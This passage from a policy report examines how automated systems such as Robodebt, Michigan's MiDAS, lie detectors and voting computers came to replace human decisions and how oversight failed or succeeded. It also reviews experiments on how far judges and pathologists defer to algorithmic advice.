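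Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the tax year and then loses her job. She earns nothing in the other 13 fortnights and truthfully reports this. To keep the sums simple, suppose the benefit is $550 a fortnight, reduced by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above $150.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual pay per fortnight | $2,000 | $0 |
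| Pay assumed by averaging ($26,000 ÷ 26) | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she received per fortnight | none | $550 |
| Benefit due on the averaged figure | not relevant | $125 |

The averaged figure is $850 above the free amount, so it cuts her benefit by $425 a fortnight. Over 13 fortnights, the system calculates a debt of $5,525, although she owes nothing. Every figure the computer used is accurate, and the error comes entirely from assuming she earned the same amount all year.

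That assumption suits people in steady jobs, who seldom need unemployment benefits. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor who analysed the government's data for the inquiry, wrote in Austaxpolicy that averaging works especially badly for students, because the Australian tax year and academic year do not coincide. He had warned about averaging in 2017 but recalled thinking the government "can't possibly have done that", according to the ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*.

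### The checks that the programme removed

The agency had compared its records with tax data for years before Robodebt. Back then, a mismatch gave a compliance officer reason to check the file, and the officer could ask an employer for payslips. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, described the new system in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017). The system automated some of the compliance officers' manual work and asked people to confirm or correct their income online. If they did not respond, or left gaps, the system filled the gaps with averages.

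The programme thus removed two protections. Officials no longer had to investigate a mismatch before the agency raised a debt, and the person accused had to find evidence that an officer would once have obtained. Because the programme went back to the 2010–11 tax year, people might have to find payslips from a casual job they had held several years earlier.

The government's plan depended on removing this work. The Royal Commission found that a February 2015 briefing linked averaging and the online process to 866,857 planned interventions and savings of about $1 billion. The agency could not have worked at that scale if it had paid an officer to examine each file. The human check had caught errors, and it had also limited how many debts the agency could raise.

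Australian social security law already allowed computer programs to make decisions and treated those decisions as the department secretary's own. But averaging income had no legal basis, because the law required the agency to work out what people had actually earned in the fortnights when they received benefits.

### Legal advice that Cabinet did not see

The Department of Human Services designed the programme and ran the payments, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for the policy and the law behind it. The law journal LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings* reports that in November 2014 lawyers at Social Services advised that averaging "did not accord with legislation". Parliament would have had to change the statute for the plan to be carried out lawfully.

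According to the Royal Commission, the briefing that went to the minister, Scott Morrison, in February 2015 acknowledged this need for legislation. He authorised the departments to develop the plan further. The proposal that went to Cabinet's budget committee mentioned neither averaging nor the legal obstacle. It was one of 51 budget proposals from the social services portfolio, and the committee approved it on 25 March 2015.

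The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that a general manager at Human Services had intentionally misled officials at Social Services while they were preparing the proposal. This was a form of evasion, because the proposal went to ministers and they approved it, but the paper they saw left out the part that most needed approval.

The Ombudsman's investigation in 2017 could have been a second check on the system. By then newspapers had reported many complaints about false debts, and the agency had paused the system. The Register's *Ombudsman slams Centrelink debt recovery system* (2017) reported that the investigators criticised the agency's testing and staff training, and found that it had known averaging was risky. But the Ombudsman also concluded that the system operated consistently with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that a senior official at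 Social Services had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the investigation. The Royal Commission had already found that officials presented the 2014 advice as if it concerned a different plan, alongside new advice that a lawyer had written under pressure.

The programme then resumed. Most of the people it targeted received their demands after early 2017, according to the Australian Government's *Government response Royal Commission Robodebt Scheme*. The programme ended only after the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised in September 2019 that aspects of averaging were unlawful. By then it had raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, as Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports.

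### What the Royal Commission found

A new government set up the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland. She concluded that the programme was "neither fair nor legal", that its results were often wrong, and that it had been flawed from the start. Part of her report examined the checks that might have stopped the programme but did not or could not: government lawyers, the appeals tribunal, the Ombudsman and the information commissioner.

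The tribunal's failure is the least obvious, because several of its members had ruled in individual cases that averaging could not prove a debt. But the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, and the department neither appealed nor changed its practice. Winning a case removed only that person's debt, and the computer kept sending the same demand to others. Holmes recommended publishing first-instance decisions that raised important points of law.

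Holmes also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first decided to take no action. An inspector criticized how the Commission's head had managed a conflict of interest, and a delegate reopened the matter. In March 2026 the Commission concluded that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and that the other four, including Morrison, had not. It did not refer the two for prosecution, because key admissions were inadmissible in a criminal court.

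The two inquiries had largely the same documents but disagreed about four people. Their evidence is therefore much stronger on what the documents contained and what the computer did than on what each official intended. Averaging was unlawful regardless of intent.

Robodebt fits only part of the fear about gradual disempowerment. In effect, a formula replaced officers as the decision-maker on debts they had once investigated. But most of the change came in one budget measure rather than in many small steps, and the people responsible hid a defect they had reason to know about. Robodebt is therefore better evidence that officials can get around an approval process than that change can accumulate unnoticed.

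### Compensation and the law that has not followed

In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced every debt based on averaging to zero, and Morrison, by then prime minister, apologised, according to the financial regulator APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024). After the Royal Commission exposed what officials knew, the lawyers for the class sought more compensation, and a second settlement, announced in September 2025, added $475 million. In September 2026 parliament passed the Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill, named after the lead claimant, to exempt payments to about 125,000 people from tax and income tests, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. Repayment could not undo the distress of people who had spent years believing they owed the state money.

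The government reformed the approval process more than it reformed automation. Holmes recommended that every new budget proposal state whether it needed a change in the law, and that ministers receive any legal advice on this point with the proposal. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reported in 2026 that the government had carried out her recommendations on the budget process and dealing with the Ombudsman.

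She also recommended considering a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, published rules and algorithms, and a body to audit them. The government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, at least in principle, but not her further call to repeal the section of the freedom of information law that keeps Cabinet documents confidential. Papers like the one that left out averaging will therefore usually not become public unless another inquiry obtains them.

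Three years later, in July 2026, *Australia lists consumer protection and a digital duty of care as AI safety priorities* (Carolino, 2026) reported that the government was still planning to develop the framework for federal agencies. In September, the independent member of parliament Kate Chaney introduced a bill that would require risk assessments before agencies automate decisions, a public register of systems, and a way for a person to override high-risk ones, according to the parliamentary tracking site OPAX (*Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026*, 2026).

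From 10 December 2026, a narrower law will require privacy policies to explain how organisations use personal information in automated decisions that significantly affect people. HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* points out that this duty can apply even where a person makes the final decision. The law requires disclosure but does not limit what a machine may decide, unlike European law, which sets some limits.

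### Michigan's fraud system

Michigan's unemployment agency switched on the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. Like Robodebt, it checked for differences between what claimants and employers had reported, and it had a similar averaging error. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the system could spread them evenly over all 13 weeks.

A man who earned $6,500 in the first seven weeks of a quarter and was then laid off would appear to have earned $500 in each of the 13 weeks. If he claimed $300 a week in benefits for the last six, the system could treat all $1,800 as an overpayment.

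MiDAS then decided whether the claimant had lied, which was worse than anything in Robodebt. It sent him multiple-choice questions about why the figures differed, often to an online account he had stopped using after finding work. If he did not answer within about ten days, or picked certain answers, the system found that he had intentionally misled the agency. Michigan then charged a penalty of up to four times the overpayment. The man in the example would owe $9,000, and the agency could take it from his wages and tax refunds.

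Fraud requires intent, which payroll records do not show, so the designers had to choose a proxy for it, and they chose failure to respond. Bovens and Zouridis described this kind of discretion. Bridge Michigan describes the system as designed to operate without human oversight.

### The error rate

Between late 2013 and mid-2015 the system flagged 53,633 cases as fraud. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the state had reviewed some of them and found the system wrong 93 per cent of the time. The Associated Press (2017) specified that this rate applied to cases the computer had decided. The state reviewed about 22,000 such cases and overturned more than 20,000, far too many to explain by chance, but the 93 per cent rate cannot be assumed to hold for all 53,633.

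The state auditor found that appeals upheld fraud in only 8 per cent of cases, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so this figure alone is weak evidence about those who did not. Many of the accused could not appeal in time because the agency had not notified them properly.

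A wider review in 2017 allows a comparison, rare in such records, between automated findings and those involving staff. Of about 40,000 findings the computer made alone, 85 per cent were wrong. Staff had some part in roughly 22,600 others, of which 44 per cent were wrong. The lower error rate may partly reflect which cases reached staff, and it was still high enough to make them a weak safeguard against false accusations.

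The system made errors against the state as well as in its favour. Michigan Capitol Confidential reported that a later audit found the agency had programmed it incorrectly and had undercalculated penalties at least half the time. Careless design explains this pattern better than a deliberate plan to overcharge claimants.

### The lawsuits

The agency stopped relying on automated findings in 2015, and its director moved to other work after the errors became public. In early 2017 the state settled a federal lawsuit and agreed to review past cases and change its procedures.

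Compensation took much longer. Grant Bauserman and other claimants had sued in 2015 over money that the agency took from them without proper notice or a hearing. In 2019, Michigan's Supreme Court rejected the state's argument that they had sued too late, at least for people whose money the state had seized recently enough. In 2022, it rejected the state's other argument, that nobody could claim damages from the state for this kind of constitutional violation.

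The parties then agreed on a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people, which a court approved in January 2024 (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). This averaged about $6,700 per person before legal costs and came more than ten years after the system started. The class was small compared with the tens of thousands of people accused through the automated system, although the state had refunded others separately.

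Unlike Robodebt, the case has produced little evidence that officials hid legal advice. The agency bought a computer system, as agencies regularly do, and this one could find people guilty of fraud. The purchase had approval, but legislators did not vote on whether a machine should judge a claimant's honesty until the results had become a scandal.

They then added a human-review requirement to the unemployment statute. The agency may no longer find fraud solely because a computer has detected a discrepancy in reported income, and an employee must examine the facts and decide independently. The rule addresses the cases with the 85 per cent error rate, but it is less reassuring about the other group, where staff had already taken part. Experiments give better evidence than Michigan's files on when human review makes a difference.

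## Comparison cases: lie detectors and voting computers

In most of the cases so far, a practice spread before anyone reviewed it as a whole, or officials bypassed the people who should have reviewed it. But review sometimes works. American courts have excluded most lie-detector evidence for about a century, and Germany and the Netherlands stopped using voting computers that their governments had approved.

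### The blood-pressure test in court

In the early 1920s James Alphonso Frye stood trial for murder in Washington, D.C. Before the trial the psychologist William Moulton Marston tested his honesty by measuring his blood pressure during questioning. The theory was that lying, unlike telling the truth, takes effort, and that the effort raises blood pressure. A truthful but nervous person's blood pressure would start high and gradually fall, while a liar's would climb as the questions approached the lie.

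Frye's lawyers wanted Marston to tell the jury about the result and offered to have him repeat the test in front of them. The judge refused both requests, and the jury convicted Frye of second-degree murder. The D.C. Circuit upheld the conviction in a very short opinion, *Frye v. United States* (1923). The court held that an expert may rely on a scientific principle only if it has "gained general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs". The blood-pressure test had not yet gained that acceptance among physiologists and psychologists.

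Under this test, a judge has to decide only whether the relevant experts think a device works, not whether it does. Most American courts followed the test for almost three-quarters of a century, according to EBSCO. A federal rule on expert evidence has since largely replaced it, although some jurisdictions still apply it, as *Frye's Backstory* (2014) notes. Judges applying the newer rule consider reliability more broadly, but they too have mostly excluded evidence from the polygraph, the successor to Marston's device that also records breathing and sweating.

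Some states make an exception to the exclusion if both sides agreed before the test to admit the results. New Mexico goes furthest. Its courts have admitted polygraph evidence without such an agreement since the 1970s, and its supreme court declined to end the practice in 2004.

Judges have given two reasons for excluding polygraph evidence. In *United States v. Scheffer* (1998), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on it in military trials because experts still disagreed about its reliability. Four justices added that deciding who is lying is the jury's job, but four others who agreed with the result would not join that part of the opinion. A more accurate polygraph could overcome the objection about reliability but not the one about the jury's role, which has never had a majority on the court.

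### Where the polygraph spread

Police could use the polygraph without showing the chart to a jury. In *Wyrick v. Fields* (1982), the Supreme Court let prosecutors use what a suspect said when an examiner asked him, just after a test, to explain his reactions. Defence lawyers also used the polygraph. Since 1975, Vermont's state police had run 30 to 70 tests a year in cases handled by public defenders, according to a journal of the American Polygraph Association (1990).

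Probation services also adopted lie detectors. Many American jurisdictions require people convicted of sexual offences to take regular tests while under supervision. In 2007 Parliament authorised compulsory tests for some sexual offenders released from prison in England and Wales. A bad result can lead to further questioning or closer supervision, which officials can order without proving anything to a jury.

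But private employers were by far the largest users. At a hearing in June 1987, published as the Senate Committee on Labor and Human Resources' *Polygraphs in the Workplace* (1987), two supporters of a ban gave estimates of how widely the tests were used. Senator Edward Kennedy put the total at more than two million a year. A trade union representative said use had quadrupled in ten years and that private employers tested more people than the police and government agencies combined.

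New York's attorney general, Robert Abrams, described two women who had worked for a department store for 12½ and 23 years. The store selected them at random for a lie detector test and fired them when they failed, although nobody had reported a theft in their departments. It would not show them the test report. The examiner now effectively decided who kept their job at that store.

Congress's Office of Technology Assessment had concluded in 1983 that some evidence supported using the polygraph in criminal investigations, but very little supported using it to screen staff. Even in investigations of a specific incident, the polygraph wrongly classed an average of 19 per cent of truthful people as liars. Abrams applied this rate to nearly two million tests and told the senators that employers had labelled at least 400,000 honest people as liars in a year. Nineteen per cent of two million is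 380,000, and this assumes that everyone tested was honest. But the rate came from the kind of case in which the polygraph performs best, so the true number could have been higher or lower.

Twenty-one states had already banned or restricted lie detector tests by employers, and New Jersey had made them a crime. Some New Jersey employers then sent their workers to New York for the test. Others hired people in New York, tested them there and quickly transferred them. New Jersey prosecuted six such cases in two years, but Abrams said many more went undetected or were hard to prove.

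### The 1988 Act

Congress dealt with the problem of state borders through the *Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988*. Most private employers may no longer require, request or suggest a lie-detector test, or punish someone for refusing one. An employer investigating a specific loss may still ask an employee to take a polygraph test, but must have reasonable grounds for suspicion, put them in writing, and have other evidence before dismissing anyone. Security firms and companies that handle controlled drugs may test some job applicants.

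The Act does not apply to federal, state or local government. Agencies such as the CIA and the FBI have continued to test applicants. The Atomic Energy Commission, however, had dropped its screening programme in 1953, partly because it added little security.

Employers could also replace the polygraph with another standard test of an applicant's honesty, the written questionnaire. The Act did not cover questionnaires because its definition of a lie detector is limited to mechanical and electrical devices. Two years after the Act passed, the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Use of Integrity Tests for Pre-Employment Screening* (1990) estimated that 5,000 to 6,000 American businesses used written honesty tests. Some questions were about theft, while others were about how often the applicant blushed or whether he made his bed. Such tests had existed since the 1920s, but many people in the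 field believed the ban had renewed interest in them.

The courts' rule was even narrower. It kept juries from using lie detector results to decide whom to believe, but detectives could still use them to choose suspects, and managers could use them to choose whom to dismiss. In what Mahoney and Thelen call drift, the rule's reach within criminal justice also shrank as guilty pleas replaced trials, because few defendants now get to the stage where a judge would exclude the results.

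The rule probably still has some effect outside the courtroom. A prosecutor who cannot show the chart to a jury needs other evidence to win at trial, and a defence lawyer who knows this can bargain accordingly. The rule protected the jury's role well, but it only indirectly protected people whose cases were decided by officials or employers outside court.

### Germany's approved voting computers

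Voting computers did receive government approval in Germany. German law had allowed vote-counting devices since 1956 with the interior minister's permission, but the early mechanical models saved too little time to justify their cost. In 1997 the Dutch company Nedap applied for approval of an electronic machine. The existing regulations did not suit computers, so the ministry amended them in April 1999, after a favourable report from the national metrology institute and a successful trial in Cologne.

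A month later, parliament removed a phrase about "separate counting devices" from the election statute, as part of a law on election statistics. About two million people in five German states voted on Nedap machines in the 2005 federal election.

A voter pressed keys on a panel, and the machine stored the vote in a removable memory module. It printed the totals at the end of the day but kept no paper record of each vote that the voter could check. Two voters, the political scientist Joachim Wiesner and his son Ulrich, complained to parliament, which rejected their objections as manifestly unfounded. The ministry had refused to publish the technical test reports, citing Nedap's trade secrets.

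The Wiesners went to the Federal Constitutional Court, the country's highest court, and largely won. In its *Judgment of the Second Senate of 3 March 2009* (2009), the court held that citizens must be able to check the essential steps of an election "reliably and without special expert knowledge". It derived this requirement from the constitution's commitments to democracy, a republic and the rule of law.

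If faulty software moves 40 of a polling station's 500 votes from one party to another, the total is still 500, so officials who compare it with the number of voters won't see the error. Recounting on the same machine would not help, because it would read the same altered data. A bad program can also affect every machine that runs it, whereas tampering with paper ballots takes much more work and carries a high risk of discovery.

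The ministry argued that expert testing, seals and secure storage made up for what voters could not see. The court held that none of these safeguards could replace citizens' ability to check for themselves. Publishing the source code would not be enough either, because only specialists could assess it. The American court in Frye's case had rejected the lie detector because experts did not yet accept it, but the German court considered expert acceptance the wrong test and ruled against a machine that the state's experts had accepted.

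Under the ruling, a voting machine could still be lawful if it also printed a paper record that the voter could check, or if it scanned paper ballots. The judges struck down the ministry's regulations but upheld the statute that allowed voting machines. They also let the 2005 result stand, because nothing suggested that the machines had malfunctioned or that anyone had tampered with them. The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association that had given the court a technical statement, nevertheless called the ruling a de facto ban, because meeting its conditions would remove the economic case for the machines.

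### The Dutch return to paper

The Netherlands depended on voting computers far more than Germany did. A 1965 law allowed voting machines, and the government actively promoted electronic ones from 1994. By the late 1990s, 95 per cent of voters used them, according to the National Democratic Institute's *Netherlands* (2013). *Electronic Voting in the Netherlands* (Jacobs and Pieters, 2009) describes the introduction of these machines as uncontroversial. Local councils liked the quick results, and few people outside government took an interest in how the machines counted.

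The Dutch machines went through an approval process, but the regulations issued in 1997 left out the most important requirement, a way to recount the votes independently. They did require the machines to survive power cuts and store each vote with a very low failure rate. A single institute, TNO, evaluated the machines and kept its reports confidential. When an Irish commission raised doubts about similar Nedap machines in 2004, the Dutch minister replied that the situation in Ireland was fundamentally different.

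Amsterdam, one of the last places to vote with pencil and paper, switched to computers in March 2006. That summer the internet entrepreneur Rop Gonggrijp and other computer experts founded a campaign called "We do not trust voting computers". They used freedom of information requests to obtain official documents and published them online. They also borrowed one Nedap machine from a local council and bought two from another.

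In *Studying the Nedap/Groenendaal ES3B voting computer*, Gonggrijp and Hengeveld describe how they worked out how the machine's software operated and wrote a version that falsified results but was designed to behave normally during a test. Anyone with brief access to a machine could install it by swapping two chips. The same key fitted all 8,000 Dutch machines, and spare keys cost less than two euros online. They also programmed the machine to play chess, after a supplier said he would like to see it do that.

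On 4 October 2006, seven weeks before a general election, national television broadcast the demonstration, in which an expert replaced a memory chip in less than five minutes. The campaigners had an interest in making the machines look bad, but anyone with the same equipment could repeat the test. It proved that fraud was possible but did not show that anyone had committed it.

The campaigners also found that a radio receiver several metres away could pick up signals that gave clues to how a person was voting. The intelligence service then found a worse leak in a touch-screen model made by Sdu. The election law required a secret ballot, so the minister suspended approval of the Sdu machines three weeks before the election, which affected about 10 per cent of voters. The campaigners cared more about whether anyone could verify the count, but the existing rules gave the minister firmer grounds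 to act on secrecy.

The government set up two commissions. The National Democratic Institute's *Re-evaluation of the Use of Electronic Voting in the Netherlands* reports that the first criticised the interior ministry for ignoring warnings, lacking technical knowledge and relying too heavily on suppliers. The second, the Election Process Advisory Commission, published *Voting with confidence* in 2007. It preferred paper ballots for their transparency but recognised that counting by hand caused problems, so it recommended machines that would print a ballot for the voter to check and put in a box.

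The government withdrew the regulations that allowed voting machines in October 2007. It then tried to build the recommended ballot printer, but the shielding needed to stop radio leaks brought its weight to almost 100 kilograms. In May 2008 the government decided to go back to paper. Parliament rejected a remaining proposal to let poll workers count votes by entering them into a machine.

This outcome has lasted. In 2016, the lower house voted down a bill to bring back electronic voting, according to *Dutch govt to explore electronic voting again* (2015), a blog post that was later updated. The intergovernmental organisation International IDEA still listed electronic voting as abandoned when it reviewed its Dutch data in December 2023.

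### Conditions the cases may share

| Case | Act that somebody could forbid | Who objected | Older method | Who settled it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polygraph in American trials | Expert testimony in court | The opposing lawyer | Witnesses and cross-examination | Appeal courts |
| Polygraph in private hiring | Asking someone to take a test | Unions and state officials | References and interviews | Congress |
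| German voting computers | Using the machine in an election | Two voters, supported by campaigners | Paper ballots | Constitutional Court |
| Dutch voting computers | Using the machine in an election | A campaign group | Paper ballots | Government and parliament |

In all four cases, opponents could point to a definite act and ask somebody to forbid it. This is harder when staff draft the decision in an appeal, because outsiders cannot see how much of the work the judges did. It also matters whether anyone has a reason to object. In a criminal trial, a lawyer will usually challenge evidence that hurts their side, but in a plea bargain there is usually no opponent to do this.

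Reversal was feasible where a working alternative existed. Amsterdam had voted on paper just months before its machines lost their approval, and any council could print ballots and recruit people to count them. Robodebt, which ended after the Solicitor-General questioned its legality, had also replaced a method that officials still knew how to use. Courts that depend on guilty pleas lack spare judges and courtrooms, and Alaska's ban on plea bargaining did not bring back jury trials.

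A court able to rule on principle seems less essential. The Dutch campaigners threatened legal action, but the government gave way without a constitutional ruling like Germany's. The court in Frye's case did not say that a machine should never judge honesty. But the German judgment had a broader effect than a finding that Nedap's machines were insecure would have had, because it also covers any future machine whose count voters cannot check.

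The reversals may also have happened because the machines offered only modest benefits. The German judges noted that officials could usually announce a provisional national result within hours without voting computers. Germany therefore lost little by giving them up, whereas employers who wanted to screen staff soon looked for a substitute for the polygraph. If small benefits explain the reversals, the same conditions may not be enough to remove a machine that saves an institution a great deal of money.

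Two technologies are too few to tell these explanations apart, particularly as several of the conditions occur together in every row of the table. The German and Dutch reversals were also not independent, because they involved nearly the same machine and the two countries' campaigners worked together. The cases were chosen because the machines were rejected, so they cannot show how often that happens under the same conditions.

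Brazil is a counterexample. It has used electronic voting machines nationwide since 2000, even though voting there is just as visible, the machines have had organised critics, and paper ballots are a familiar alternative. Its congress passed a law in 2015 requiring a printed record of each vote, but the Supreme Court suspended that requirement in 2018 and struck it down in 2020 on the grounds that printing could endanger ballot secrecy.

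## Experiments: whether human review keeps the decision human

Opponents of lie detectors and voting computers wanted to get rid of the machines, but legislators often accept a machine and require a person to make the final decision. Michigan's legislature did this after the state's fraud scandal. Case files seldom show whether such a rule works, but researchers can test it in an experiment by showing people the machine's output in some cases, withholding it in others and comparing the decisions.

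### A bail score in Wisconsin

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, researchers led by Harvard's Access to Justice Lab tested whether a risk score changed judicial officers' decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin. Soon after an arrest, these officers set the terms of the person's release before trial. They can accept a signature bond, which is only a signed promise to come back, or require cash bail, which the person must deposit with the court before being released.

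The score, called the Public Safety Assessment, draws mainly on a person's age and criminal history. It rates the risk of missing a court date and the risk of committing a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and flags a raised risk of violence. A second formula uses these ratings to recommend either a signature bond or cash bail. The judge may ignore the recommendation.

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes how court staff calculated the score for every case but gave the judge a printout only if the case number ended in an even digit. Prosecutors could not influence the case number, so this was much like tossing a coin. The judge always had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the person's record, job and family.

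Imai and colleagues found that the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions in 1,891 cases from the first year. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues counted how often the judge and the formula agreed in a slightly updated version of the same data (*Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, 2024).

| Judge's decision and formula's recommendation | Score hidden (943 cases) | Score shown (948 cases) |
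|---|---|---|
| Both signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Both cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Judge signature bond, formula cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge cash bail, formula signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| **Total agreement** | **69.9%** | **75.5%** |

By these counts, judges matched the recommendation 70 per cent of the time when they could not see it. A recent review of the field, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, instead reports 70 per cent as the rate at which judges who saw the score followed it.

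Agreement is therefore a poor measure of deference. In 100 typical cases, the judge would agree with the formula in 70 without the printout and in about 76 with it. So the printout changes about six decisions on balance, or roughly one in five of the 30 in which the judge and the formula would otherwise have disagreed.

Chance would also produce some of the agreement. With the score hidden, the judge chose a signature bond in 75 per cent of cases, and the formula recommended one in 64 per cent. Independent random choices at those rates would match 57 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.64 + 0.25 × 0.36).

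The increase of 5.6 percentage points has a standard error of 2.0, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in how often the judge made errors, either by setting bail for someone who would have behaved or by releasing someone who then misbehaved. They also did not find that the judge was especially good at picking which recommendations to override.

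*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarises the final results for the whole trial. The effect was larger than average for people with high scores. Among those rated 5 for the risk of a new crime, 58 per cent received a signature bond when the score was hidden and 45 per cent when it was available. Yet new crimes, missed court dates, days in jail and racial disparities did not change significantly. Griffin and colleagues suspect that the score distinguished poorly between risky and safe people, and that bail deterred hardly anyone.

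A score can still settle a case when a judge is undecided. PBS Wisconsin reported on a Dane County hearing at which the prosecution wanted $300 in cash bail from a man with three pending cases. The official called it "a close call" and followed the score, which favoured a signature bond.

Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced in a December memo, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, that staff would print scores for all eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020. Even a county that had agreed to an unusually careful trial made the tool routine four years before the final results showed that it brought no measurable benefit.

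One trial in one county is also limited evidence. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, point out that the experiment Imai and colleagues analysed involved only one judge. That judge saw the score in about half the cases, and might have given it less weight to treat everyone alike. If so, the trial understates the influence the score would have if it appeared in every file. Raji and Liu also model the opposite possibility, in which a judge who sees too many high-risk warnings starts to disregard them. *Triage Score* (2026) uses data from another randomised trial of the same score to assess and improve it.

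### Judges who overrode the advice

Virginia provides evidence from many more judges. In the early 2000s its courts began using a risk score when sentencing people for non-violent felonies. The sentencing guidelines recommended alternatives to prison or jail for low-risk offenders, defined as those who scored below a cutoff. People just below and just above the cutoff are nearly alike, so a sharp difference between their sentences probably comes from the recommendation.

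Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that people just below the risk-score cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than people just above it, and that their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. A difference of a point or two therefore affected sentencing, but judges diverted fewer than half of the people the guidelines recommended for diversion, and they appeared to use the score less over time.

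Judges were especially reluctant to act on high risk scores for young defendants. Youth raises the score because young people reoffend more, but courts have traditionally treated it as a reason for leniency. Stevenson and Doleac estimated that full compliance would have raised the incarceration rate of young defendants by 15 percentage points relative to older ones, but the actual increase was 4 points. In the version published in 2024, they again concluded that judges' discretion had played a large role, and they found no detectable gain in public safety or reduction in incarceration.

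Virginia introduced another score for sex offenders, which allowed longer sentences for those at high risk, but sentences for this group became shorter overall. One explanation Stevenson and Doleac offer is that a low score protected judges from blame if they were lenient and the person reoffended. If so, the judges were using the score to serve their own interests.

Laboratory studies also find that algorithmic advice has limited influence on people's predictions. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, participants in an experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues changed their predictions in only 7 per cent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. Green and Chen found that advice made people's predictions more accurate, though still clearly worse than the algorithm's own, which people could have matched by always deferring to it.

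Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance. This is the strongest evidence against the idea that judges readily hand over their decisions. It comes from real courts as well as laboratories, and in Virginia the tool's influence shrank, whereas under a theory of creeping automation it should have grown.

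Two things weaken the reassurance. First, the tools were poor. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial instruments that scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on a common measure of predictive accuracy, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Most instruments use old statistical methods, and the review identified only one in real use that relied on advanced machine learning. A judge may be right to ignore weak advice, and might follow better advice much more often.

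The other is that judges may already have been using a different shortcut. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study by Ebbesen and Konecni in which judges said they weighed many factors when setting bail but seemed to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. If that still holds in some courts, a judge who overrides a score may be deferring to a prosecutor, so a person still makes the decision, but not necessarily the person the law names.

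The quality of overrides also varies between judges, so a rule that guarantees the power to override does not ensure any particular standard of judgement. The review describes a study of 62 judges by Angelova and colleagues, in which some judges did better than the algorithm's recommendations. These judges were less likely to release people who were accused of violence or whose cases had aggravating circumstances. Less successful judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although the address predicted little about their conduct.

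### Experts who gave way to wrong advice

Medical experiments can measure automation bias more directly than bail trials, because researchers know the right answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task after a two-week break with an AI system's estimates shown to them. In each round, half the images had a time limit.

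The AI improved the experts' performance overall. But experts who had been right on their own switched to a wrong answer after seeing a wrong AI estimate, at a rate of about 7 per cent. Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier studies in other medical fields found rates of 6 to 11 per cent. Time pressure made these mistakes larger but not more frequent. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

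In their final answers, the experts gave the AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own first estimate. An expert who weighted the two equally would settle on 50 per cent after first thinking that 40 per cent of the cells were cancerous and then seeing an AI estimate of 60. The experts gave the AI's estimate more weight under time pressure, though still slightly less than their own.

The 7 per cent is not comparable with Dane County's 5.6 points. The pathology figure counts correct judgements that became wrong after bad advice, whereas the Dane County figure is a net movement towards the formula's recommendations, good or bad. Researchers cannot observe whether someone who stayed in jail would have committed a crime if released, so they cannot mark each recommendation as right or wrong.

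The two settings also differ in ways that probably affect how much people defer. At the bail hearing, both lawyers received the printout whenever the judge did, so either could argue against it. The judge had information that the formula lacked, and goals besides predicting behaviour. The pathologists had an image and a number. An official who checks fraud alerts alone at a screen, with more alerts waiting, works in conditions closer to those of the pathologists. In Michigan, staff who did such checks still let many false fraud findings through.

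### From scores to drafts

A language model's draft may well influence a judge more than a risk score would, because the model can supply the reasons and the written order, which a score leaves to her. The hypothetical rent judge can reject a score just by choosing another outcome, but to reject a draft she has to write the order herself, with 299 others due that month. The draft may also omit a fact that would have changed her mind, and she may never learn of it.

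Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review excludes document generation, so its finding about over-reliance does not cover AI-generated drafts. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, cite an experiment by Schwarcz and colleagues in which law students used AI tools for tasks such as drafting and analysing letters and complaints. Their productivity rose by about 30 per cent to more than 100 per cent, depending on the task. Gains of that size would give a court with a backlog a strong incentive to use AI for drafting.

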